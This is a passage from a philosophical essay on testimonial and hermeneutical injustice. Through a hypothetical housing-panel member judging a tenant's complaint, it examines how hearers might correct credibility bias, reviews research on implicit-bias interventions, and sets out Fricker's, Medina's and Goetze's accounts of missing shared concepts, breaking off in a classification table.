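Suppose, for illustration, that the credibility a hearer gives a speaker runs from 0 (no belief) to 1 (complete belief). The evidence supports giving Dana 0.7, but because of his schema Martin gives her 0.5. *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) discusses a norm that hearers should match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. It objects to a version of the norm that would oblige people to judge everyone they hear, including strangers they overhear in the street. That objection doesn't apply to Martin, because his job is to judge complaints.

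His bias, *b*, is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. If he adds a correction *k*, his new error is |*k* − *b*|. This is smaller than his old error only if 0 < *k* < 2*b*, so he has to add something between 0 and 0.4. The table also shows the result for a second, unbiased hearer who had already given Dana 0.7 but applies the same correction because he has resolved to believe people like her.

| Correction added | Martin then gives | Martin's error | Unbiased hearer then gives | Unbiased hearer's error |
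|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 (the maximum) | 0.3 |

Martin halves his error by adding either 0.1 or 0.3, but adding 0.5 leaves him further from the truth than when he started. Any correction makes the unbiased hearer's judgement less accurate.

Martin himself may be unbiased on some days. Suppose he adds 0.2 for everyone who talks like Dana, but his schema lowers his judgement, by 0.2, in only a quarter of those cases. Without the correction, his average error is 0.05. With it, he gets the biased quarter exactly right and the other three quarters wrong by 0.2, so his average error rises to 0.15. If he adds only 0.1, he is wrong by 0.1 every time, which is still worse than making no correction. A correction no larger than the bias, applied to everyone,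 reduces his average error only if the bias is present in more than half the cases.

This result assumes that two small errors are no better than one error twice as large. If large errors matter disproportionately, a very small blanket correction can still be worthwhile. For example, adding 0.05 in every case reduces Martin's average squared error from 0.01 to 0.0075. It may also be better to err on one side. If believing Dana only means that someone from the association visits the building, trusting her a little too much wastes an afternoon, which is less serious than leaving her problem with the neighbours unresolved. That would change if the panel could evict the neighbours on her word.

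Martin probably also believes the neighbours too readily, because they come from his sort of town and soften everything they say. Fricker concentrates on speakers who get too little credibility, but Sullivan and Alfano accept other philosophers' arguments that excess credibility deserves attention too. Suppose that the neighbours deserve 0.4 and Martin gives them 0.6. Even if he corrects his judgement of Dana perfectly, she will come out only 0.1 ahead of them when she should be 0.3 ahead. In a dispute between two parties, a hearer who only revises upwards will leave any excess credibility uncorrected.

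Martin cannot measure his bias directly, because nobody can observe the credibility he would have given Dana without the prejudice. But he could estimate it from his record. If he found twenty past complaints from people who talk as she does, had given each a credibility of 0.5, and learned that somebody had investigated them all anyway and found fourteen to be true, his best estimate of the bias would be 0.2. With only twenty cases, though, the true proportion could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9, so the bias could be anywhere from zero to 0.4. Few panel members will ever have even that much data about themselves.

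As Alfano describes it, Sherman worries that even someone with a policy of raising the credibility they give stigmatised speakers would not know when to raise it or by how much. Fricker's advice to judge more tentatively is sensible here. Martin can honestly say that Dana's credibility lies somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9, and that uncertainty is a good reason to look into her complaint before voting on it.

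### Being able to adjust

A hearer who knows roughly what to do may still correct too little or too much. Alfano thinks some under-correction is more or less guaranteed, because research on anchoring shows that people who adjust from an initial figure tend to stop too soon. Martin starts from 0.5 and might stop at 0.6, but by the arithmetic above that would still halve his error. Under-correction is an objection to the claim that the virtue will neutralise a prejudice completely, but it is no reason to stop trying. Overshooting does more harm, and it also happens. In some experiments, people who thought a piece of context was improperly influencing them tried to discount it and ended up biased in the opposite direction.

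Correcting a judgement also takes attention. Alfano mentions that constant vigilance about one's own biases is exhausting, and whoever is judging Dana may have already seen eight other tenants that afternoon and have little attention left.

Linda Martín Alcoff raised a more basic difficulty in *Epistemic Identities* (2010), asking whether a voluntary practice can correct an involuntary prejudice. On Fricker's own account, prejudice affects hearers largely through shared images, which may contradict their beliefs. Hearers don't choose to have these images or decide when they take effect. The corrective virtue, however, consists mostly of deliberate acts, such as reflecting on a judgement and revising it. If deliberate effort can change only what a hearer is aware of and controls, much of his prejudice is out of reach, however conscientious he is.

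*Replies to Alcoff, Goldberg, and Hookway on Epistemic Injustice* (Fricker 2010) answers by citing Margo Monteith's work in social psychology as evidence that people can regulate their own prejudiced responses. In Monteith's model, a person who is committed to being unprejudiced notices his own prejudiced response and feels guilty. He then pays attention to the circumstances, so that similar ones later cue him to slow down. Suppose a colleague tells Martin after a meeting that he was unfair to a tenant. Martin is embarrassed, thinks back, and remembers that the tenant spoke in a flat voice and looked at the table. When Dana comes in and looks down, he remembers the embarrassment and takes more care.

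If this works, Alcoff's argument fails because it assumes that effort has to control the prejudice itself. Martin does not control his reaction to Dana, but he uses it as a warning and overrides it by controlling the verdict he gives afterwards. Madva likewise stresses that a stereotype can come to mind without affecting someone's considered judgement. He cites Burns, Monteith and Parker (2017), who found that people drew fewer stereotypical inferences, and were less likely to find racist jokes funny, after someone pointed out the gap between their commitments and their responses.

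That is good evidence that people can adjust, but the researchers had identified the bias for them and could appeal to commitments against prejudice that the participants already had. Martin can learn to treat a flat voice as a cue because somebody told him about it. Alcoff's conclusion still seems right for prejudices that he hasn't noticed and nobody around him has pointed out, and a person who grew up among people with the same prejudice may have many of those. Even when Martin has a cue, he learns from it only that he should take care, not whether Dana deserves 0.6 or 0.9.

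Both sides recognise remedies other than noticing one's own biased judgements. Madva argues that practice can retrain the biased reaction itself, and Elizabeth Anderson would rather make institutions just than rely on each hearer's virtue. Fricker agrees that individual virtue is only part of the solution and that structural mechanisms are essential.

### Whether humility and open-mindedness help

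According to Alfano, Sherman is willing to consider epistemic humility as a substitute for testimonial justice. One clear attraction of such a general virtue is that Martin would not need to know which prejudices he has. Psychologists have studied two candidates. Intellectual humility is recognising that one's own beliefs may be wrong. Actively open-minded thinking is being ready to consider other opinions and contrary evidence before reaching a conclusion. Both ought to reduce myside bias, the tendency to look for and weigh evidence in ways that favour one's existing beliefs.

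Intelligence does little to reduce myside bias. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) describes an experiment in which American students read about a car much more likely than ordinary family cars to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. Some students read that the car was German and had to say whether the United States should ban it. The others read that it was a Ford and had to say whether Germany should ban it. The students were more willing to ban the German car from American roads than the American car from German roads, and those with higher test scores showed about as much bias as the rest.

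Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, report that scores on questionnaires measuring open-minded thinking do not predict who avoids myside bias. They call this a paradox. The questions are about giving contrary evidence a fair hearing, and people with high scores perform well on many other reasoning tasks, so one would expect them to do better here too. This may be another case of the blind spot, in which people who sincerely value open-mindedness fail to notice when they are not practising it.

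The evidence on humility is somewhat more encouraging. Bowes and colleagues (2022), in *Stepping Outside the Echo Chamber*, studied two samples of nearly 500 people each and found that those with more intellectual humility had less political myside bias, on both the left and the right. This is a correlation, so it does not show that becoming humbler would make people less biased. Studies of humility also rely heavily on self-report, and people who overestimate how reasonable they are may well overestimate their humility too. Alfano suspects that humility is even harder to cultivate than testimonial justice, because monitoring one's own humility seems a bad way to become humble.

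Political opinions are also rather different from Martin's problem. Madva cites evidence that people who are more willing to question their intuitions are quicker to recognise injustice and protest against it, but this evidence too concerns attitudes to society at large. None of these studies measured how far a hearer believes a particular speaker. Martin finds Dana unconvincing, but he may have no opinion about people like her that he could hold more humbly.

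Becoming less sure of himself would not necessarily raise the credibility he gives her either. At 0.5 he is already as undecided as he can be about whether she is telling the truth, so further doubt about his own judgement gives him no reason to move to 0.7. If humility helps, it is more likely to do so by making him willing to ask her another question, or to listen to a colleague who says he has misread her.

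## Changing the reaction itself through practice

Asking Dana another question may help Martin judge her complaint, but her flat voice will still sound evasive to him, and he will have to correct his first reaction again with the next tenant. Madva thinks Martin could also retrain the reaction itself, and that becoming a better hearer has to include this. Philosophers who write about epistemic virtue mostly discuss how people notice and correct their first reactions. Madva says they do this because they assume, wrongly in his view, that the reactions are too hard to change, either because people are born with them or because society instils and reinforces them too thoroughly.

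Many psychologists used to share the assumption. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) recounts that in 1999 John Bargh called automatic responses a "cognitive monster" that deliberate effort could hardly affect. Soon afterwards other researchers found that scores on implicit tests changed after brief experiences, and hundreds of experiments followed. Madva's thesis depends heavily on what those experiments measured and how long the changes lasted.

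### How practice might retrain a reaction

Madva's first example concerns people's tendency to blame an outsider's bad behaviour on his character but attribute his good behaviour to circumstances. In Situational Attribution Training, which Stewart and colleagues tested in 2010, participants practise choosing situational explanations for such bad behaviour. They might see a photograph of a Black man, read that he arrived at work an hour late, and have to choose whether a power cut reset his alarm clock or he is unusually irresponsible. According to Madva, this practice made situational explanations come to mind more readily and racial stereotypes less readily, though he would like to see such studies replicated with larger samples.

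A version for Martin might show him a tenant looking at the table and have him choose between "She has already told this to four officials" and "She is hiding something." After a few hundred rounds, the first explanation might come to him unprompted. He could also practise without a screen. Madva suggests that a teacher could resolve to think of three situational explanations whenever a student frustrates her.

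Psychologists have proposed several other methods. One is to pair a group repeatedly with things that contradict its stereotype, so that a new association competes with the old one. Another is an if-then plan, in which a person decides in advance how to respond to a particular cue. Martin's plan could be "If a tenant looks down, I will ask her to give a date." Perspective-taking means imagining oneself as a member of the group in a particular situation, which may make its members seem psychologically closer. Contact means meeting members of the group and getting on with them, which can change both what a person thinks the group is like and how much he likes it.

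If pairing or contact works, it should undo the schema. An if-then plan leaves the schema in place but overrides it, with less effort than reflection requires. The two results may be hard to tell apart once the response has become automatic. If Martin always asks for dates without thinking about it, he may have stopped hearing flat voices as evasive, or he may still hear them that way and have a second habit that overrides the first. To find out, one would have to observe him where nothing prompts him to ask for dates, such as at a party. *A Virtue Ethics Response to Implicit Bias* is optimistic about either outcome. It argues that people can use deliberate control to build automatic responses that reflect their values, and recommends this over only restraining the bad ones.

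### Testing the brief exercises

In *Reducing implicit racial preferences* (2014), Calvin Lai and colleagues compared 17 brief exercises. Eight lowered participants' implicit preference for White people over Black people on a test taken straight afterwards. Exercises that asked participants to take other people's perspectives or to consider egalitarian values did not. The most effective was a second-person story in which a White man attacks the reader on a street late at night and throws them into the boot of his car, and a young Black man later knocks the attacker out.

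In *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, the second part of the same project, Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016) tested whether the effects lasted. They used the eight successful exercises and a sham that taught participants to fake the IAT by slowing down when Black faces shared a key with bad words and speeding up when White faces did. The first experiment had 1,021 students from a Canadian and an American university, and the second had 5,295 from 17 American universities. None were Black. The students took the IAT straight after their exercise and again, on average, about three days later in the first experiment and two days later in the second. A control group did no exercise. The table combines both experiments and shows how far each group scored below the control group, in standard deviations.

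| Exercise (Lai and colleagues) | Reduction at once | Reduction days later |
|---|---|---|
| Faking the test (sham) | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| Rescue story | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| If-then plan to think "good" on seeing a Black face | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Practice test with admired Black and notorious White people | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Simulated dodgeball with Black teammates against unfair White opponents | 0.39 | 0.09 |
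| Story of a camp after a nuclear war, with Black friends and White enemies | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Reading and writing in favour of multiculturalism | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Pressing a key when a Black face appears with a good word | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Watching Black faces with good words and White faces with bad ones | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The effects had almost vanished by the second test. In the larger experiment, the average D score of students who read the rescue story fell from 0.58 to 0.27, then rose to 0.43 by the second test, when the control group scored 0.48. The remaining effect was no larger among students who returned sooner, so it probably wore off within about a day.

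Eight of the nine delayed figures are still above zero. This could be because a little of the effect survived, or because the control group that all nine groups share happened to score slightly high that day, which would make every exercise look slightly better than it was. The if-then plan came closest to a lasting effect, but Lai and colleagues think its result was probably a false positive, because they made so many comparisons.

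The immediate effects aren't good evidence of changed associations either, since the sham lowered scores twice as much as the best real exercise and presumably changed nobody's associations. Five of the eight real exercises also told participants what to have in mind during the test, such as the story they had just read or the thought "Black = Good". Those students may simply have done as they were told. If so, they were overriding their associations, and they stopped when nobody was there to prompt them. The other three exercises, which come closer to retraining the association, lowered scores by 0.27 on average at first, compared with 0.39 for those five. These results are not good evidence that any of the exercises undid a schema.

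Still, this is a weak test of Madva's thesis, because he recommends practice and these students did only one short exercise. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* contrasts laboratory effects, which fade quickly, with the long-term shift in American attitudes. That shift shows that implicit associations can change, but not how to change them. Lai and colleagues leave open whether implicit preferences resist lasting change or whether their exercises were too weak.

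### Whether lower scores change behaviour

Longer training is rare in this research. Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Only 3 percent of the samples received more than one session, and fewer than 7 percent had any data on change over time. Because the studies compared many procedures, the researchers used a network meta-analysis, which also compares two procedures indirectly, using studies that tested each against the same third procedure.

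Procedures that tried to weaken an association lowered implicit scores by 0.23 standard deviations compared with a neutral task, and those that gave people a goal of being less biased lowered them by 0.29. Effects on behaviour were smaller, and among the procedures meant to reduce bias, only those that tried to weaken an association directly had a detectable one, of 0.10 standard deviations.

A lower score for Martin matters to Dana only if it makes him treat her more fairly. If it does, procedures should change behaviour by changing scores, which statisticians call mediation. Forscher and colleagues looked for mediation in 63 samples and found no evidence of it, though they caution that problems with measurement or method could have hidden it.

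An effect of implicit associations on behaviour could easily go undetected. Across the studies that reported it, the correlation between implicit scores and behaviour was only about 0.09. Suppose all of that correlation is causal and an exercise lowers scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Behaviour should then improve by 0.23 × 0.09, or about 0.02 standard deviations. An experiment would need nearly 80,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting so small an effect, almost as many as took part in all 492 studies. The meta-analysis therefore cannot rule out that implicit associations influence behaviour, but it does suggest that lowering people's scores by this much is a poor way to make them behave better.

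Even the effects on scores are probably overestimated. Forscher and colleagues estimate that statistically non-significant results were about 0.37 times as likely to appear as they should have been, which suggests that some experiments with such results were never published. In 82 percent of the samples, all the participants were university students. *Performance-related feedback as a strategy to overcome spontaneous occupational stereotypes* cites a warning from an earlier meta-analysis that single-session studies test whether people's current responses change, not necessarily whether the underlying stereotypes do.

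Reviewers have mostly failed to find an intervention they can recommend. *Interventions designed to reduce implicit prejudices and implicit stereotypes*, a systematic review, found none reliable enough for practical use and concluded that their current use cannot be called evidence-based. *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* cites the same review as showing that perspective-taking worked better than imagining people who defy a stereotype. Lai and colleagues found roughly the opposite in their contest. Given these findings, Martin would have little basis for choosing an exercise.

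### A programme to break the habit

Patricia Devine and her colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison developed a more ambitious programme, which treats bias as a habit. The university's *Empowering people to break the prejudice habit* traces stereotypic biases to messages heard so often in early childhood that they become default ways of thinking, even for adults who reject them. Breaking a habit takes awareness, motivation and effort over time, so the programme teaches people methods they can keep using in daily life.

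Devine, Forscher and colleagues (2012), in *Long-term reduction in implicit race bias*, tested it on 91 non-Black psychology students. All of them took the race IAT and learned their scores. The 38 students in the control group then went home, while the other 53 watched a 45-minute interactive slideshow about how implicit bias arises and what harm it can do. It taught five strategies:

- replacing a stereotypical response with a considered one
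- imagining people who defy the stereotype
- finding out about someone as an individual
- taking the other person's perspective
- looking for opportunities for contact

The students thought of situations in which they could use each strategy, and later reported how they had got on.

The trained students' average D score fell from 0.47 to 0.32 after four weeks and was 0.30 after eight. The effect lasted much longer than any in Lai's experiments. But the control group's score rose from 0.42 to 0.54 over the first four weeks, which accounts for nearly half of the difference between the two groups' changes in that period. After adjustment for starting scores, trained students scored 0.19 lower than the control group, but with so few students, the data are compatible with a difference anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.32.

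If the effect is real, the students may have undone the schema or become practised at overriding it, and the IAT cannot distinguish between the two. Students who said they were likely to use the strategies had lower scores later, which fits the idea that practice matters. However, the researchers did not assign students to practise more or less, so the keener ones may have differed in other ways. The students' stated racial attitudes did not change, but they became more concerned about discrimination and more likely to say that they would act with more bias than they should.

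Forscher, Mitamura and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the prejudice habit*, repeated the experiment with 292 students and measured the outcomes every other day for two weeks. This time implicit bias fell in the control group as well as in the trained group, so the drop cannot be attributed to the training. A likely reason is that the students took the IAT repeatedly, and people's scores tend to drop as they get used to the test. The training did raise concern about discrimination for the full two weeks, but its effect on students' awareness of their own bias declined in the second week.

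Two years later, the researchers invited the students to what looked like an unrelated study. The trained students who took part were more likely than the others to object on a public online forum to an essay endorsing racial stereotyping. Forscher and colleagues argue that such changes in what people know and believe about race do more for long-term behaviour than a lower implicit bias score does. *Developing scientifically validated bias and diversity trainings that work* reports that two larger trials replicated the gains in awareness and concern, and calls the eight-week fall in implicit bias unprecedented. According to *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care*, nobody has reproduced that fall.

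The retest therefore provides no evidence that the programme undoes schemata, and it did not measure whether students overrode them when judging a particular person. The programme mainly seems to help with the first two steps of correction that Wilson and Brekke described, noticing an influence and wanting to correct it. The students also became more sensitive to other people's biases. If Martin took the course, he might object when a colleague sneers at a tenant and still find Dana unconvincing. But if the colleague took it, she might tell him that he had misjudged Dana.

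### Changes that lasted longer

Madva cites some results that held up better. In 2016 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported that door-to-door canvassers reduced voters' prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. In Hungary, Simonovits, Kezdi and Kardos (2018) had people in their mid-twenties play a 20-minute online game in which they made choices as a member of the Roma minority. The players reported much less prejudice against Roma immediately afterwards and at least a month later, and less prejudice against refugees, whom the game did not mention. They were also 10 percent less likely to say they intended to vote for the far-right party. The researchers had registered their plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to report only flattering results.

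These effects may have lasted partly because the researchers measured people's stated opinions. In Lai's larger experiment, students' stated racial preferences on the two occasions correlated at 0.86, while their implicit scores correlated at only 0.27. Stated attitudes are steadier from day to day, so a change in them is more likely to last a month. Such a change may also be harder to produce, since none of Lai's exercises reliably changed students' stated preferences.

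The content of the exercises probably mattered too. Pairing faces with words for a few minutes teaches people nothing they could put into words. A voter may remember what the canvasser said, and a player may remember what happened to his character, and either could think about it again when the subject comes up. Alternatively, the players may have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for. The result for refugees makes this a little less likely, but players who wanted to look tolerant could have guessed the hoped-for answers about refugees too.

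Many Hungarians presumably absorb prejudice against Roma while growing up, so the game addressed an inherited assumption. Judging by what the players said, it partly undid that assumption, but their answers don't show whether they also reacted differently on meeting a Roma stranger. Madva concedes that the study did not directly test whether players believed Roma testimony, though he thinks the implications are clear because perspective-taking is a way to understand other people's views. Understanding a group better is not quite the same as knowing when one of its members is telling the truth. Martin might learn a lot about life in Dana's part of town, vote for the party that would improve it, and still think that Dana herself was exaggerating.

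An experiment with mock jurors comes closer to his situation. Madva reports that jurors became less likely to find the defendant guilty when researchers encouraged them to take the defendant's perspective. Perspective-taking changed the judgement itself, so it may be an override. But a lower conviction rate is an improvement only if the jurors had been too harsh, and blanket leniency would make unbiased verdicts worse.

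The other lasting results come from the games that Madva cites for reducing the blind spot. He says the work of Morewedge and colleagues (2015) and Dunbar and colleagues (2014) shows that the benefits carry over to other kinds of problems. The training also targets anchoring, confirmation bias (a close relative of myside bias) and the habit of judging how likely something is by how typical it looks. These are mostly not inherited schemata. Martin probably did not learn to anchor from his town, although he did learn there what a liar sounds like.

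That difference could help explain why the training lasts. A player can find out from a game at once that he got a problem wrong, feedback that Martin seldom gets. And once a player has learned to look for contrary evidence, his surroundings do not keep reinforcing the opposite habit, as they might reinforce a stereotype. Forscher and colleagues think ordinary life is likely to undo a short-term change in associations unless people actively maintain it.

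Such games might still help indirectly with an inherited schema. If Martin had learned to look for evidence against his first impression, he would ask Dana for a witness, and her answer might change his mind. This general habit of inquiry would override the schema, but Dana could sound as evasive to him as ever. He might also forget to use the habit at a complaints hearing, because he may not recognise the hearing as the kind of problem he practised on.

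Training for the particular task may therefore work better. *A Brief Online Implicit Bias Intervention for School Mental Health Clinicians* notes that the few programmes with longer-term effects and a meaningful impact on behaviour were designed for a specific audience and targeted bias in an identified process. A housing panel would practise on tenants' complaints, ideally old ones that somebody had investigated. Many employers provide much cheaper training. Madva concedes in *Resistance Training* that many bias trainings are too brief and oversimple, and that organisations and their staff use them partly to signal that they care.

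### Whether a trained habit survives a change of situation

Training on old complaints would help Martin little if his fairness depended on the time of day. Situationists argue that features of a situation, often irrelevant ones, influence behaviour more than character does, so stable virtues are rare. Madva mentions a study reporting that judges deny parole when they are hungry just before lunch. If hunger has that effect on a judge, Dana's chances may depend on her place on the agenda.

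The implicit bias experiments seem to support the situationists. A short story lowered students' scores by half a standard deviation, but a day or so later the scores had nearly returned to their original level. Such a large and brief change is hard to reconcile with a firm trait, good or bad.

The objection leaves defenders of virtue with an awkward choice. They can say that a just hearer gives people the credibility they deserve in all sorts of circumstances, but then hardly anyone is a just hearer. Or they can define the disposition so narrowly that many people have it, for instance as fairness towards tenants when one is unhurried and well fed, but then it no longer looks much like a virtue.

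Madva replies that situationists risk undermining their own argument. If situations are so powerful, a good hearer has to take them into account when judging what people do, and Situational Attribution Training shows that people can practise this. Awareness of situations then becomes part of the virtue. This is a good answer about situations that affect speakers, since Martin would judge Dana better if he considered what it is like to speak in front of a committee. It is less convincing about those that affect hearers, because a judge can know the effects of hunger and still be harsher before lunch.

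He could do something about it, though, such as eating earlier or leaving the difficult cases until the afternoon. An if-then plan works similarly, by making a feature of the situation trigger the better response. Neither requires a consistent character, but the person does have to know which situations affect him.

Madva also points out that people differ in how easily a situation sways them. Situationists often cite experiments on conformity, but the need to share other people's beliefs varies from person to person, so he thinks training could work on it. He adds that "we have basically no idea just how flexible these dispositions are." That is fair, since few experiments have trained anyone for longer than an hour, but it counts against confident optimism as much as pessimism.

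For Martin's panel, a narrow disposition might be good enough. He could practise on past complaints, in the room where the panel meets, until he routinely asked quiet tenants for dates and witnesses. If he still distrusted flat voices on the telephone at home, Kotsonis would probably hesitate to call him epistemically just, but the habit would still help Dana, who only meets him at the hearing.

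## Listening when the shared concepts are missing

Dates and witnesses could establish that Dana's neighbours made the remarks she reports. But Martin might believe every word and still not see what she is complaining about if he lacks the concept for such a wrong. Fricker calls such problems hermeneutical, meaning they concern interpretation. Her main example comes from Susan Brownmiller's memoir of the American women's liberation movement.

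Oliveira's *Hermeneutic Injustices* recounts the case of Carmita Wood, an administrator at Cornell University in the mid-1970s. A distinguished professor used to jiggle his crotch when he stood near her desk, and brushed against her breasts while reaching for papers. After a Christmas party he cornered her in a lift and kissed her against her will. She developed chronic back and neck pain from the stress and eventually quit. When she applied for unemployment insurance, she had no widely understood way to say why she had left, and her claim failed. She then met other women with similar experiences and found lawyers for an appeal. The group looked for a name only after that, and wanted it to cover "a whole range of subtle and unsubtle persistent behaviors". Somebody suggested "harassment", and they agreed at once on "sexual harassment".

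Wood had some words for her experience before that. Fricker (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, says that Wood found the professor's behaviour upsetting, intimidating and demeaning, but was somehow aware that these descriptions did not capture it.

A missing concept is not unjust in itself. Oliveira points out that nobody in a society without the concept of bacteria experiences anything as a bacterial infection, and this ignorance may wrong no one in particular. Fricker thinks the gap in Wood's case was unjust because women were largely excluded from the professions that supply a society's shared meanings, such as journalism, politics, academia and law. She calls this exclusion hermeneutical marginalisation. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when someone tries to make an important experience intelligible, to herself or to a person who needs to understand it, and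 fails because of this marginalisation.

Disbelief helps such gaps persist. If one panel after another dismisses tenants like Dana, nobody collects enough of their accounts to see what the accounts have in common.

### What the virtue requires

When a speaker has trouble making herself understood, a hearer with hermeneutical justice suspects a gap in the shared concepts before he suspects that she is foolish or talking nonsense. He sees that she is "struggling with an objective difficulty and not a subjective failing", a phrase Beverley quotes in *Speak No Evil*.

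This means Martin can no longer treat his own incomprehension as evidence against Dana. He doesn't have to believe her yet, but he does have to listen differently. Beverley lists several ways to do this that Medina recommends, including knowing when to keep quiet, noticing silences and letting the speaker decide where the conversation goes. If there is time, he and Dana can look together for a description they both understand. He can also seek corroboration from people in a similar position, who may tell the same story just as haltingly. If the panel has to move on, he can reserve judgement and record that he did not understand the complaint, rather than that it was unfounded.

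Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, adds that a just hearer is humble about the concepts he is used to. The hearer should understand an unfamiliar interpretation before criticising it, and help spread it if it is good.

### Why a gap is harder to correct than a low estimate

When Martin merely underrated Dana's credibility, he could in principle fix the mistake by raising his estimate from 0.5 to 0.7. No such adjustment will help him here. Suppose she reports forty remarks in a fortnight and he gives every report full credibility, 1.0. He now believes that the neighbours said forty harmless things. He may even believe that she is miserable, and conclude that she is oversensitive. He still lacks a category in which forty harmless remarks can add up to one harmful course of conduct.

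The steps that Wilson and Brekke set out for removing an unwanted influence all become harder when the shared concepts are missing. The hearer has to notice that a concept is absent, which is difficult because another concept usually already covers the experience. Wendy Sanford, another of Fricker's examples, was a wealthy Republican who became depressed after the birth of her son in the 1960s. She and her husband blamed her depression on a failing in her. Then a friend took her to a feminist meeting, where she learned in forty-five minutes that other women had the same condition. Goetze notes that in a case like hers the person may have an intelligible but false belief about her experience. Martin's idea that Dana is oversensitive is like that. It accounts for everything he has heard, so he has no sense that anything is missing.

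A mistaken concept can also prevent understanding when the right one exists. Katharine Jenkins has argued that popular myths about domestic abuse compete with its legal definition, so victims struggle to make themselves understood in court. Beverley thinks such cases are not hermeneutical injustice, because the concept is obscured rather than absent. Either way, a juror who believes the myths would probably not notice anything wrong.

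Martin can learn to treat a flat voice as a warning because he will hear it again, but no single sound signals a missing concept. Goetze's hearer instead considers whether the speaker is likely to belong to a marginalised group. This may help with Dana, but it would not have helped Joe Rose, who is stalked by a religious fanatic in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*. Joe is an educated, white, middle-class man who understands exactly what is happening to him. The police do not understand it and, as Fricker puts it, have no box for it on their form. An officer who listened for missing concepts only when talking to disadvantaged people would have missed this one.

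Even if Martin suspects that he lacks a concept, he doesn't know which way the gap distorts his judgement. With the right concept, he might find Dana's complaint more serious than he thought, or less serious, or about something else. He also can't acquire the concept just by trying, as he could raise an estimate. Somebody has to teach it to him or work it out with him.

Some speakers really are confused. Beverley accepts that a teacher may reasonably think a student is confused when the student can't put a question about difficult philosophy into words. Suppose that twenty tenants a year puzzle Martin and that only two of them lack a shared concept. If he gives all twenty an extra half-hour, he spends ten hours, nine of them on people who were confused. That seems a reasonable amount of time for a housing panel to spend, but an office with thousands of claims to process could hardly do the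 same.

### Whether the concept is really missing

Medina, Rebecca Mason and Kristie Dotson have each objected that Fricker overlooks what marginalised people already know. Marginalised people often understand their experiences very well and have words for them that other people don't share. Goetze calls this hermeneutical dissent. His example is Tyler Ford, an activist who is agender, meaning without a gender. Ford learned the concept in LGBTQ+ communities and can explain it clearly, but still meets strangers who can't make sense of it.

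The dispute is partly about what Fricker means by the collective hermeneutical resource, or stock of shared concepts. Suppose people where Dana grew up have only the concepts {insult, joke, dripping}, while people in Martin's town have only {insult, joke, prank}. "Dripping" means making many trivial remarks to one person until she moves away.

- Medina takes the collective stock to be everything that any group has, which is {insult, joke, prank, dripping}. Dripping is then in the stock, and there is no gap for Dana to fall into.
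- Mason and Dotson take Fricker to assume that there is only one stock of concepts, on which everyone depends. Either everybody has the concept of dripping or nobody does, so dissent is impossible.
- Fricker replies that she means only what the groups have in common, {insult, joke}. Dripping is missing from that stock, though Dana has known about it all her life.

Fricker says her original account already allowed for cases in which one group has a concept that others lack. For example, within a couple of years of their first meetings, feminists were using "sexual harassment" fluently among themselves while many employers still had no idea what they meant. Beverley is sceptical because a theory can usually be extended in several incompatible ways, so the fact that Fricker's can be extended to these cases does not show that it covered them from the start.

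More importantly for Martin, the critics have changed the description of his task. Medina (2013), in *Imposed Silences and Shared Hermeneutical Responsibilities*, argues that a gap in shared concepts exists between particular people, and that it is a mistake to attribute it to a whole society. He also thinks hearers can wrong a speaker even while taking her information seriously. If the panel lets Dana list what the neighbours said but decides alone what it amounts to, it treats her as an informant and not as an inquirer. In a fair exchange, each side must be able to take either role.

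Some hearers could learn the missing concept but choose not to. Gaile Pohlhaus calls this wilful hermeneutical ignorance. People in dominant positions refuse to use the concepts that marginalised people have developed, and so continue to misunderstand whole areas of life. Dotson calls the resulting wrong contributory injustice. The speaker has adequate concepts but cannot contribute what she knows, because the hearer insists on using prejudiced ones. Martin could use Dana's concept if he chose to learn it, whereas Wood's claims office could not have used a concept that nobody had yet formulated.

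Such a refusal need not be malicious. According to Oliveira, a concept spreads slowly among people who gain nothing from it. Seeing certain conduct at work as sexual harassment served women's interests but not men's, even those of well-behaved men. If Martin accepted that dripping was a real wrong, he would have more complaints to deal with, and he might have to reconsider how his own town used to treat newcomers. He may never consciously weigh any of this and may simply find the word silly.

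Alertness does little about a refusal, because Martin can be fully alert to the possibility of a missing concept and still dislike the one he is offered. Beverley's definition of hermeneutical injustice separates lacking a concept from refusing one. It requires that the speaker is marginalised and struggles to make a harmful experience intelligible, that the hearer fails to understand because he lacks the concepts, and that neither of them is to blame for the lack. Wilful ignorance does not meet the last condition. But the distinction may be hard to apply. If Martin has never asked what the word means, Dana cannot tell whether he lacks the concept innocently or is avoiding it.

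She may also be doubly wronged, like the mothers with post-partum depression. Charles Mills, in a passage that Fricker quotes, describes a similar "double handicap" in which white hearers disbelieve people of colour and also exclude their categories from discussion. Even if Martin learned to trust Dana, he might still dismiss her vocabulary.

### Goetze's six species

Goetze argues that the basic harm in all these cases is that an important experience is unintelligible at a crucial moment. The harm is cognitive if the person can't understand the experience herself, and communicative if she understands it but can't make others understand it.

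Goetze classifies the cases by whether the speaker has the concept, whether her own social group has it, and whether some other group she talks to has it. This gives eight possible combinations. He assumes for simplicity that members know whatever their group knows, which rules out the two combinations in which her group has the concept but she does not. In the remaining six, the concept is missing from the common stock of concepts.

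| Goetze's name | Who has the concept | Example | What a just hearer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effacement | Nobody | Wood, before the women met | Help her look for a description, and for others with the same experience |
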